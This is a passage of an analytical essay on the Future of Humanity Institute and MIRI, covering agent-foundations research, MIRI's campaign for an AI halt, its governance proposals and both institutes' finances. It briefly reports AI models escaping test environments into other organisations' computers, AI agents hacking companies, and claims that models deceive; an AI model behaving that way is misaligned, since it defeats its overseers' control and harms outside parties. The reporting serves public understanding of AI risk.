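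Garrabrant and Eisenstat also continued to publish. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache and colleagues, December 2024) proposed a new way to describe cause and effect. The usual diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, work best when somebody has already chosen variables at the same level of detail. They work badly for something like a photograph, where the pixels completely determine larger facts such as the position of a ball. The new method covers both levels. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of alignment research, names Eisenstat as one of the paper's six authors. It is less clear who paid either man for his work after 2024.

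Eisenstat's own theory, condensation, has attracted more interest. It is about how to divide a description of the world into concepts. For example, someone might repeatedly roll two dice from a bag of differently weighted dice, listing each total and which two dice produced it. A good description of a long list would include how each die is weighted, because this helps explain many of the totals, and someone could work it out from any reasonably large part of the list. Everything else about a total is the luck of that roll.

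Suppose two people separately describe the same list, and both descriptions meet conditions of this kind. Then the hidden factors in one description should match those in the other, and anyone who knows the first set can nearly work out the second. The two people would therefore arrive at the same concepts. Eisenstat's paper contains a theorem along these lines.

It would be good news for alignment if something similar were true of people and AI systems. A person who asks an AI to protect a forest needs it to mean roughly the same thing by "forest", and to keep that meaning after it has learned more physics and biology than the person knows. In January 2026 Demski wrote that most of his hope for a precise account of ideas such as agency and corrigibility came from this theory. He had already written a detailed review, *Condensation*, to make the theory better known.

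The theory is still far from complete. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) lists open problems, the first of which is that the best examples, such as the dice, are artificial. Ordinary scenes are more difficult. A picture of a tree contains information about the whole tree and about each branch, and the two overlap. The strictest version of the theory can separate them if the tree is much larger than the branch, but many real objects do not differ that much in size.

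Agent foundations therefore survived as a very small field. The *Shallow Review* page estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time on natural abstractions, the group of theories that includes condensation. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference, the third of its kind, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with room for about 35 people.

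AFFINE also survived, but its largest activity by 2026 was teaching. *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) describes a month-long seminar at which 30 participants learned about the hardest parts of alignment, mostly from one another. The mentors included Demski and Jan Kulveit, who had run the pandemic forecasting project at FHI. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it. The organisers deliberately did not ask them to produce anything, so it is too early to say whether the seminar will lead to better research. The organisers were planning another seminar and a fellowship that would support people for longer.

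The unsent open letter argued that agent foundations should be kept going in case AI systems became able to help with it. That argument looks stronger now than in 2024, because by 2026 they could help. The AFFINE organisers quote Demski as saying that one of Anthropic's models had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, and that he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress". If AI speeds up the mathematics enough, a theory that would have taken decades may arrive in time. The organisers add that AI is much better at solving a well-defined problem than at working out which problem to solve, so the field will still need people who understand what they are looking for. The organisers have an interest in saying so, since they train such people, but the need for them is also a reason to regret the months that Demski spent on grant applications.

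### Did secrecy and specialisation make it harder to find work?

Demski did not enjoy working in secret. He accepts that some research should stay private, mainly when it could make AI more dangerous, but his time at MIRI left him with "a somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive work. The researchers always thought something would happen if they made a good enough discovery, but he never really knew what. He also thought the lack of outside feedback slowed the research considerably, though some of his colleagues disagreed. After he left, he began opening some of his research calls to the public.

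Secrecy probably did not hurt Demski's search for money very much. The agent-foundations team had published more than the rest of MIRI. In his funding appeal, he could point to a doctorate, 19 papers, 12 of them peer-reviewed, and more than 200 posts on LessWrong, including an illustrated introduction to agent foundations that he wrote with Garrabrant. He also had many unpublished results, and publishing more of them might have strengthened his case. But the funds that turned him down or kept him waiting knew his work well enough to judge it.

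The engineers who left in 2020 probably suffered more. Some had spent two or three years on software that nobody outside MIRI could see, for a project that its leader said had largely failed. They presumably relied on their general programming skills, which were in demand in California, and said little about their work at MIRI.

Secrecy caused a different problem on Kwa's team. The researchers needed Soares's permission to share his ideas but not their own, and because they had joined to learn how he thought, they could hardly tell the two apart. They would have had to discuss where each idea came from before sharing it, which discouraged them from sharing anything. By the end Kwa was less worried about sharing most of the work, because after a year without impressive results, little of it seemed dangerous.

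Specialisation was a bigger obstacle than secrecy, but only for people who wanted to stay in their speciality. Demski believed he could earn a good living elsewhere, but several people, including some at MIRI, advised him to carry on with roughly the same research. Kwa did switch to work that organisations were hiring for.

MIRI's change of mind cannot have helped those who stayed. A funder with no firm opinion about agent foundations would want to know what MIRI thought of it, and MIRI had just stopped paying for it. FHI's researchers did not have this problem, because Oxford had closed their institute without criticising their research, and its statement recognised FHI's "important contribution" to the field.

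## What has MIRI done since, and has the change been borne out?

Two small teams replaced MIRI's research programme. One tries to convince politicians and the public that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and the other works out how governments could stop companies from building it. Since 2024 they have produced a bestselling book, a draft treaty and a series of papers. Public opinion has moved closer to MIRI's view, but no country has agreed to a halt.

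### "Shut it Down"

In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide. It expected legislators to treat this like any other demand and bargain it down to a useless compromise. It believed they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was the death of everyone, "including their children".

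Several people had advised Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She replied that many other organisations already did that, and that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. MIRI might lose some invitations by being blunt, but it would keep its reputation for honesty. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* later described this as a bet that people were sick of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if someone made the case plainly.

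MIRI planned to start with material that would stay useful for years, such as a book and a new website, and then use interviews and social media to lead people to it. It decided not to organise protests or build frightening demonstrations of AI, since other groups were better at both. It also wanted to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited.

The communications team had two people at the start of 2024 and hired three more by the end of April. Its first year was slow. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the staff agreed on the need for a halt but not on what would persuade anyone else. Senior colleagues knew how clever technical people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group doubted the other's approach. The website missed its planned launch dates,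 and some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published.

### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that because developers grow modern AI by training it, developers cannot choose what it will end up wanting. They conclude that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they say this is not hyperbole.

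The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. According to MIRI (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed it, among others.

Reviewers were more divided. According to Wikipedia's article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in *The New York Times*, while *The Guardian* made it a book of the day and one of its best science books of the year. Transformer's *Book Review* concluded that Yudkowsky had not written the masterpiece that would finally push governments to act. In one favourable *Book Review*, the reviewer accepted only that superhuman AI would *probably* kill everyone, but thought this was reason enough not to build it. That weaker claim is easier to defend, and MIRI's policy hardly depends on the stronger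 one.

### A team to design the halt

MIRI had hoped to have a technical governance team of five to eight people by the end of 2024. In 2026, the team's page listed three researchers, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and Peter Barnett, and listed Thiergart as a former lead. The page may be incomplete, since it omits William Brewer, who helped announce the team's research fellowship in December 2025.

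The team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares four possible futures. Governments could continue today's light regulation. One country could try to take control of AI development. Rival countries could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Or countries could build an off switch together and use it. The team thought that every future except the last carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

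In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement to bring about that last future. It would limit the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use in training an AI, and restrict certain kinds of AI research. The training limits are sensible because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as researchers learn to get the same ability from less computing, so the agreement has to cover research as well. The research restrictions would be much harder to enforce, because a few people can work on a good idea without a huge data centre.

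The Spectator's *The end is nigh* attacked the book's suggestion that nuclear powers should be ready to strike a country that breaks the ban. Its reviewer thought this had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war, and doubted that the great powers would trust one another to keep to the ban. The team has at least worked on the problem of trust. Scher studies how countries could verify each other's compliance, and in late 2025 he was invited to speak about this to scientific advisers of the UN Secretary-General. But verification only reveals cheating, and governments would still have to decide how far to go to stop it.

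The team also comments on bills and sat in on the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for AI companies. William Brewer and Peter Barnett planned an eight-week fellowship for early 2026 that paid $1,200 a week.

MIRI still does some alignment research, which it described at the end of 2025 as "a small amount" without saying how many people worked on it. Its 2026 budget put most of the governance work under research and gave no separate figure for alignment.

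### MIRI in 2026

At the end of 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and MIRI was planning to hire more. In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. Alana Horowitz Friedman and Rob Bensinger wrote in MIRI's June newsletter that AI StopWatch also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that readers interested in these subjects will stay to read about the risk of extinction. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in Seoul.

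Soares has largely become the second spokesperson MIRI was looking for. He gave a talk at Harvard and joined a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons and appeared on Fox News a few months later. MIRI has also moved a little towards the grassroots campaigning it ruled out in 2024. In the June newsletter, it advertised a protest march in San Francisco and asked readers to urge their political representatives to support a halt.

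### Is the argument any good?

In *More Was Possible*, Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares do not change their minds. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured AI as hand-written code and had little faith in neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. Modern AI works quite differently, but he still reaches the same conclusion. Collier pointed out that today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, so training them this way might make them safer.

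Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, answered this criticism in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, speaking only for himself. He argued that Yudkowsky's case never depended on how people would build a superintelligence. Like Demski, he used the example of a chess program, whose victory is easier to predict than its moves. He reasoned that Yudkowsky could similarly be wrong about neural networks and right about the outcome. Sabien wrote that any machine able to end wars or cure ageing would be extremely hard to make safe, and harder still if nobody understood how it worked internally. He added that the book's online supplement deals at length with the point about human writing.

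One participant replied that "very hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies", because an AI might win and then strike a deal with people, or it might have no aims of its own and remain a tool. MIRI would need to know how the actual machines work to rule out such cases, the participant argued. Sabien did not accept that he had retreated to a weaker claim. He said that current models already deceive and hack as MIRI had predicted.

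Another critic said Yudkowsky had still preferred the older, rule-based kind of AI in about 2015, but later checked the old conversations and withdrew the recollection as unreliable. The larger disagreement remains. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, criticised the book for its lack of empirical evidence. They have a commercial interest in the debate, but the weakness they identified is real. If we accept Sabien's chess argument, almost nothing we might learn about real AI systems could count against MIRI's conclusion. And if he counts bad behaviour by these systems as evidence for MIRI's conclusion, he should count their good behaviour as at least some evidence against it.

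Donors complained that MIRI's record is hard to assess. One asked MIRI to list its projects and their costs, and to explain how it could tell which had succeeded. Sabien answered that MIRI tries unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and that donors who want a measurable product should give to someone else. He called agent foundations and the book "slam dunks" and said the research push of 2020 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

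This answer is candid but doesn't help a donor much. MIRI had given up on the agent-foundations team, so the team can only have been a clear success by some other standard, such as its influence on researchers. The book sold well, but MIRI wrote it to bring about a halt.

### The premises, three years on

MIRI changed course because it thought that AI was advancing too fast for alignment research to keep up, and that the public and governments had become willing to listen.

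MIRI was right that AI would advance quickly. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa helped develop this measure. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, most of which involve software. If the trend continued, they would reach about 170 hours, a working month, in autumn 2027. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence in early 2028 if nobody slows development. In 2023, the typical MIRI researcher expected AGI, a lesser milestone, in about 2032.

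These figures don't show whether alignment research can keep up. In the summer of 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. The leading companies evidently could not keep their models within limits, which fits MIRI's pessimism, but better research and more careful testing might prevent such failures.

The public has become more receptive too. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) includes a September poll by Quinnipiac in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people can be somewhat concerned about many things without voting on them, and the question was not about whether they wanted a halt.

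Politicians have gone further than seemed likely in 2024. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a forum on the existential threat of AI and complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

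World leaders also called for restraint at the United Nations that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another group that campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical solutions. In November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

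Even AI developers have asked for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed giving government the power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, but that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

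By December 2026 no major power had committed to a binding international halt. Amodei's plan is close to the kind of compromise MIRI warned about in 2024. There may also be too little time for a treaty. Jurkovic argued that most campaigners were working on plans that could not produce results in the next six to 12 months, and that they should instead press the AI companies directly or seek a law in California. A draft treaty is an especially slow plan by that standard.

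### Who changed people's minds?

None of this shows that MIRI caused the shift. A person who became worried about AI in 2026 had many other reasons. AI agents had hacked real companies. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* covered Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Other campaigners, including Miotti (2026) in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, were making the same demand as MIRI. The editor of the news site Zeteo introduced Soares's essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) by pointing to a week of warnings from AI researchers and executives.

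Interest in MIRI's message seems to depend heavily on the news. According to Howe, journalists wanted more interviews in 2023 than MIRI could give, but demand fell in 2024, just as MIRI was building a team to meet it.

MIRI has some evidence of influence. Several members of Congress told its staff that the book had affected their thinking, though MIRI did not name them and they may only have been polite. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) mentions that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January. A survey before and after Soares's Harvard talk found that it affected the audience's views. But people who attend such a talk are unusually interested in the subject, and some may soon have returned to their earlier views.

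Better evidence could come from asking the staff who drafted the Sanders bill what they had read, or from comparing the bill's wording with MIRI's draft agreement. MIRI could also send its briefing to a random half of the offices it hopes to reach and see whether those offices later act differently from the rest. As a rougher test, pollsters could check whether opinion moved earlier in countries where the book was translated first, since it was available in Spanish, Italian and Japanese by June 2026 but not yet in German. The effect of one book might well be too small to see in a national poll, though.

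### Did the abandoned research become more valuable?

Faster progress in AI can also count against MIRI's decision. Agent foundations is largely mathematics, and AI has become very good at mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. MIRI's newsletter treated this as a warning about AI capabilities, but the same capabilities could help researchers prove difficult theorems. Demski, who was on MIRI's old team, already finds AI helpful.

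How much this matters depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose the theory MIRI wanted was 20 years away in mid-2024, and the team had carried on at the same pace until the end of 2026, leaving 17 and a half years of work. If AI then made all the work ten times faster, the team would finish in the second half of 2028. But if AI sped up only the proofs, and the proofs were half the work, the other half alone would take almost nine years. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about safe agents follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions fit a real AI.

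MIRI could still be right that the theory will come too late. Even in the optimistic case, it would be finished a few months after Jurkovic's date for superintelligence, though a one-year slowdown would then be enough for it to be ready in time. Jurkovic expects superintelligence very soon and puts most of his hope in a pause, but he still wants some people to work on alignment and control, especially for the first AI systems that do research themselves.

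MIRI could not have known in June 2024 how good AI would become at mathematics, so this is a stronger criticism of keeping to the decision than of making it. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donations have since roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI could now pay a few people to work on agent foundations again without giving up its campaign for a halt.

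## Was lack of money the cause?

Neither FHI nor MIRI had run out of money. FHI left a large part of its biggest grant unspent, and MIRI had about $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, six months after it parted with its agent-foundations team. But FHI needed the Faculty's permission to use its grants, while MIRI's leaders could pay for a new strategy without asking their donors first.

### FHI's income

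FHI had little money for most of its existence. According to Sandberg, the Oxford Martin School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million for a programme on future technology from 2012 to 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. The total was about £4.2 million over 11 years, or less than £400,000 a year. About 60% of it came from the Martin School.

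In those years a shortage of money could have closed the institute. Someone at FHI complained that it had too little unrestricted money, which it could spend on any of its purposes, and so "we have to chase academic funding pots". The same person worried that private donors would see the less relevant work that resulted and decide not to give.

After the success of *Superintelligence*, FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then became the main funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

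However, the £13.3 million was a maximum. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives a slightly higher maximum of £13.4 million over three years. By January 2021, when the foundation last updated the total, it had committed $12.25 million (about £9.4 million at $1.30 to the pound) and made the remaining £4 million or so "conditional on successful hiring".

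### How the money went unspent

The hiring freeze therefore hurt FHI's finances. FHI could not spend salary money on people it was not allowed to appoint, and it could not meet the condition for receiving the rest of the award.

Suppose the imaginary institute of 40 people, which loses about a quarter of its staff each year, spends £80,000 a year on each person. Keeping all 40 posts filled for three years would cost £9.6 million. If the institute has that money but cannot replace anyone who leaves, it spends only about £6.2 million, and its surplus grows to £3.4 million over the three years because its staff is shrinking.

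FHI's actual balance is not public, and neither is what happened to the leftover money.

Sandberg calls the foundation's funding unrestricted, but this is only loosely true. Although FHI could choose its own research questions, the largest parts of the 2018 award were for the research scholars, the biosecurity team and the AI governance team. If the Faculty would not let FHI hire for those groups, FHI could not simply spend the money on something else.

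Open Philanthropy kept making grants after the freeze began. It lists several, including $939,263 for doctoral students and $3.1 million in 2021 for the research scholars. The $3.1 million was to go through the university, even though the Faculty had stopped FHI from raising funds and taking new scholars. Perhaps the Faculty made an exception, or the money was meant mainly for scholars who were already there. Neither the Faculty nor Open Philanthropy has explained this.

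The foundation also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operating costs, and sent it through the charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK instead of the university. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* dates this grant to November 2021. When Tanya Singh left seven months later, FHI had a donor willing to pay for administration, but an outside charity could not give anyone a post at Oxford.

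### Did FHI receive money from FTX?

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried seemed likely to become a second major donor. Fortune (2022) reported that he had committed to giving away his whole fortune, once estimated at $22 billion or more. The FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began work that February. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. According to ABI's (2023) summary of a Reuters report, some university researchers lost promised grants, while others tried to pay money back before anyone ordered them to.

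There is no sign that FHI received money from FTX. Ough describes the hopes at Trajan House and the trips to the Bahamas, but does not mention a grant to the institute. Sandberg does not list FTX among FHI's major funders. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives the institute's funding as of July 2022, when those hopes were highest, and names only Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Individual researchers may have received something, or FHI may have had a promise that nobody wrote about. But as far as anyone has shown, FHI lost a possible funder and some of its reputation when FTX collapsed, but none of its existing budget.

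Funding from Bankman-Fried would have helped FHI most if it had left Oxford, because an independent institute would have needed money held outside the university to pay its staff. However, Open Philanthropy had already paid for some of FHI's administration through an outside charity, so he was not the only possible backer for a move.

### MIRI's accounts

MIRI's finances are much easier to follow because US charities file public tax returns. The figures below are from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes.

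| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5 million | $6.1 million | $8.6 million |
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million | $9.6 million |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $29.6 million |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $23.8 million |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million |

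In December 2019 MIRI was still raising money to expand its research. MIRI (2019) asked donors for $1 million so that it could start 2020 with 15 to 18 months of reserves and keep hiring. MIRI (2020) then announced a two-year grant of $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, which together with an earlier grant would cover about 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* confirms $6.24 million of this. The other $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, but Open Philanthropy dropped its partnership with him and other funders paid instead.

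MIRI had plenty of money in December 2020, when Soares wrote that its main project had largely failed. In the same update, MIRI told supporters it would not hold a fundraiser that winter, partly because it had already received so much.

MIRI still received large donations after the failure. In May 2021 it announced its largest ever in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous cryptocurrency investor had donated digital tokens, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million in Ethereum's currency. With the second half of Open Philanthropy's money, these gifts come to about $24.4 million. That is consistent with the $25.8 million in donations on MIRI's tax return for that year, since the remaining $1.4 million is a plausible total for all other donors.

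The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the last $5.6 million became available in 2025. The announcement mentions no restriction on what MIRI could spend the money on. The yearly limits also meant that part of the gift would remain after MIRI had changed its strategy.

Over the next three years, MIRI spent $18.7 million and received $3.4 million in donations. New donations therefore covered less than a fifth of its costs while its leaders were deciding what to do, down from three quarters in 2019. This is weak evidence about what donors thought of the change, because MIRI was not holding fundraisers.

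### Could MIRI have afforded to keep its researchers?

MIRI was in no danger of running out of money. It had projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024, but its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) gives a final figure of $6.5 million. Even so, in December 2024, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

MIRI could have afforded to keep the agent-foundations team. Demski later budgeted $144,000 for a year of independent research. Employing five such researchers at twice that cost each would have added about $1.4 million a year to MIRI's spending, which it expected to be up to $7 million in 2025. Its runway, or how long its reserves would last at its planned rate of spending, would have fallen from about 27 months to 23.

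Money may have mattered a little. Earlier in 2024, MIRI had expected its reserves to fall below two years' spending by December, and it was hiring for two new teams. Its reserves stayed above that level because its investments did well and its costs were apparently lower than expected. But if MIRI had still believed in agent foundations, it could have hired more slowly elsewhere.

### From 15 months to more than three years

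A year later MIRI did need to raise money. In its appeal of December 2025, MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left if nobody gave any more. At its median budget for 2026 of $8 million, that would last 15 months. MIRI aimed for two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it was $6 million short. The bestselling book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

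MIRI raised $3.4 million that December. According to MIRI, about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and SFF added $1.6 million. In early 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The runway at the start of 2026 changes as follows, with the second column of months based on the upper end of MIRI's budget projections:

| | Reserves | Runway at $8 million a year | Runway at $10 million a year |
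|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fundraiser | $10.0 million | 15 months | 12 months |
| With the $3.4 million raised | $13.4 million | 20 months | 16 months |
| With the two later gifts | $26.3 million | 39 months | 32 months |

These donations would multiply reserves of $10 million by 2.6, and MIRI said its reserves had "roughly tripled", so it may have started with a little less than $10 million. If it then spent $8 million a year, it would have had about $19 million left in early December 2026, enough for a little over two years, not counting later donations or investment gains or losses.

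SFF's contribution was conditional, like part of FHI's 2018 award. SFF promised to match up to $1.6 million in donations that MIRI raised by the end of the year. By Christmas Eve MIRI had raised $515,000 and stood to lose nearly $1.1 million of the match, but donors gave another $1.3 million in the last week of the year. MIRI could meet its donor's condition by asking more people for money, but FHI needed the Faculty to let it hire before it could meet its own.

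### A few large donors

Both institutes depended on very few funders. By July 2022 FHI had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy and less than $250,000 from SFF. Of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised in its fundraiser and the weeks that followed, Moskovitz gave about 61%, while the 350 donors gave 11%.

Much of the money came from Moskovitz's fortune. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said its mission would stay the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). MIRI attributes the $10 million gift to Moskovitz himself, not to Coefficient Giving. Either way, he has been a major source of money for FHI's expansion, MIRI's research and now MIRI's campaign for a halt.

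FHI's main donor was still recommending grants while the Faculty was preventing the institute from hiring. MIRI's main donor, Open Philanthropy, gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite having "strong reservations" about the research agenda and finding the quality of the work hard to judge. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.75 million over three years.

That grant was for general support, as was the one in 2020. A research grant would normally have obliged MIRI to do the research or renegotiate with the donor, but with general support MIRI could drop its project and keep the money when Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in it.

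MIRI did not need to raise most of its budget each year, which was useful to an organisation prepared to admit failure. Otherwise, it might have been tempted to keep a failing project going because donors liked it. It would also have had to persuade donors to pay for campaigning before it had any campaign to show them.

The disadvantage is that donors had little influence over what replaced the research. MIRI described Buterin's 2021 gift as a contribution to its "research program", but three years later it was putting policy and communication first. At the end of 2024, it did not know how many of its old funders would support the new work. A donor who had given because they believed in agent foundations could object or stop giving, but MIRI had enough in reserve that it would not need their money for years.

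When MIRI finally asked for donations, many of its earlier supporters gave again. In the December 2025 fundraiser, 155 returning donors gave 62% of the $1.8 million that came from individuals, and 195 new donors gave the rest. By then the agent-foundations team had been gone for 18 months. MIRI announced no conditions on the two large gifts that followed, so its leaders may be as free to change course as they were before.

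## What made these institutes fragile, compared with similar ones?

FHI and MIRI both had money when their researchers lost their posts, so something else must have made them fragile. Their histories suggest five weaknesses. FHI needed its host university's consent to operate, and it grew faster than its management could handle. MIRI based most of its research on one theory of what work was useful. Both relied heavily on one or two leaders, and both did work that outsiders found hard to judge.

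Any of these weaknesses could plausibly end a research group, but other groups have had them and survived. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had few of them, yet it closed at the end of July 2025. GPI studied how people can do the most good and belonged to the same Faculty as FHI. In November 2024, Ough had described it as a comparable institute that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy.

### Needing a host's consent

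A host can end a research group by refusing new appointments and waiting, without dismissing anyone or criticising the group's work. The Faculty did roughly this to FHI. The obvious way for a group to avoid this is to leave its host, as FHI's largest team did in 2021.

That team was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. It grew out of a research group at Yale and came to Oxford in 2017. Four years later its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to GovAI, the university would not let him hold both posts, and the centre could not remain part of Oxford unless he did. It decided to become an independent nonprofit.

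Sandberg blames the Faculty's restrictions instead, but the two explanations are compatible. GovAI had already considered becoming a nonprofit because it expected much less administration, and most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway. It also had reason to be tactful in public because several FHI researchers still needed the university's approval to work for the new organisation. The job at DeepMind may have determined only the timing of a move that the Faculty had already made attractive.

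According to its relaunch announcement, GovAI stayed in Trajan House, received money from Open Philanthropy, and used the Centre for Effective Altruism as a temporary fiscal sponsor. FHI's remaining researchers had the same neighbours and the same main donor, so they could probably have made a similar move if they had been willing to give up Oxford's name.

Losing the name does not seem to have hurt GovAI much. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships in 2025, and it accepted 81. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as the year before, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, as many as FHI had at its peak. Some of this was luck, because interest in AI governance had boomed, but GovAI could hardly have grown this much under a hiring freeze.

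Staying at a university can also work. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started in 2012. Its first executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had made peace with the Faculty's head of administration while he was at FHI. In 2023 CSER appointed a new director to a five-year post funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute. CSER said it could not have recruited a director without this support, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge*.

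Cambridge therefore let CSER spend a donor's money on a new appointment, which the Faculty had largely stopped FHI from doing. CSER may also be more firmly rooted in its university. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a staff list from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, includes an assistant professor among the research associates and managers. A university cannot as easily close a group by letting research contracts run out if some of its members hold ordinary academic posts. But CSER still needs both its university and its donors, and somebody will have to pay for a director after 2028.

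### Dangers that remain without a host

MIRI had no host institution, which protected its leaders from outsiders. But its agent-foundations researchers depended on MIRI as a hosted institute depends on its host. MIRI employed them, held the money, and could decide that it no longer wanted their work. They lost their jobs within months, while FHI took years to wind down.

A host that wants to part with a team can make the separation much easier. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, decided to move its work on advanced AI into a new foundation called Arq. The centre's *Advanced AI programme finds a new home* named Arq's leader and said the foundation would be financially and operationally independent. When MIRI let its team go, the researchers had no such organisation to join and had not agreed on a leader.

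A group that relies on a fiscal sponsor also depends on the sponsor staying open. When the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit outside this field, decided to close, all the organisations it sponsored had to move to new sponsors within months. GovAI called 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation, so its own "temporary" arrangement may have lasted about three years.

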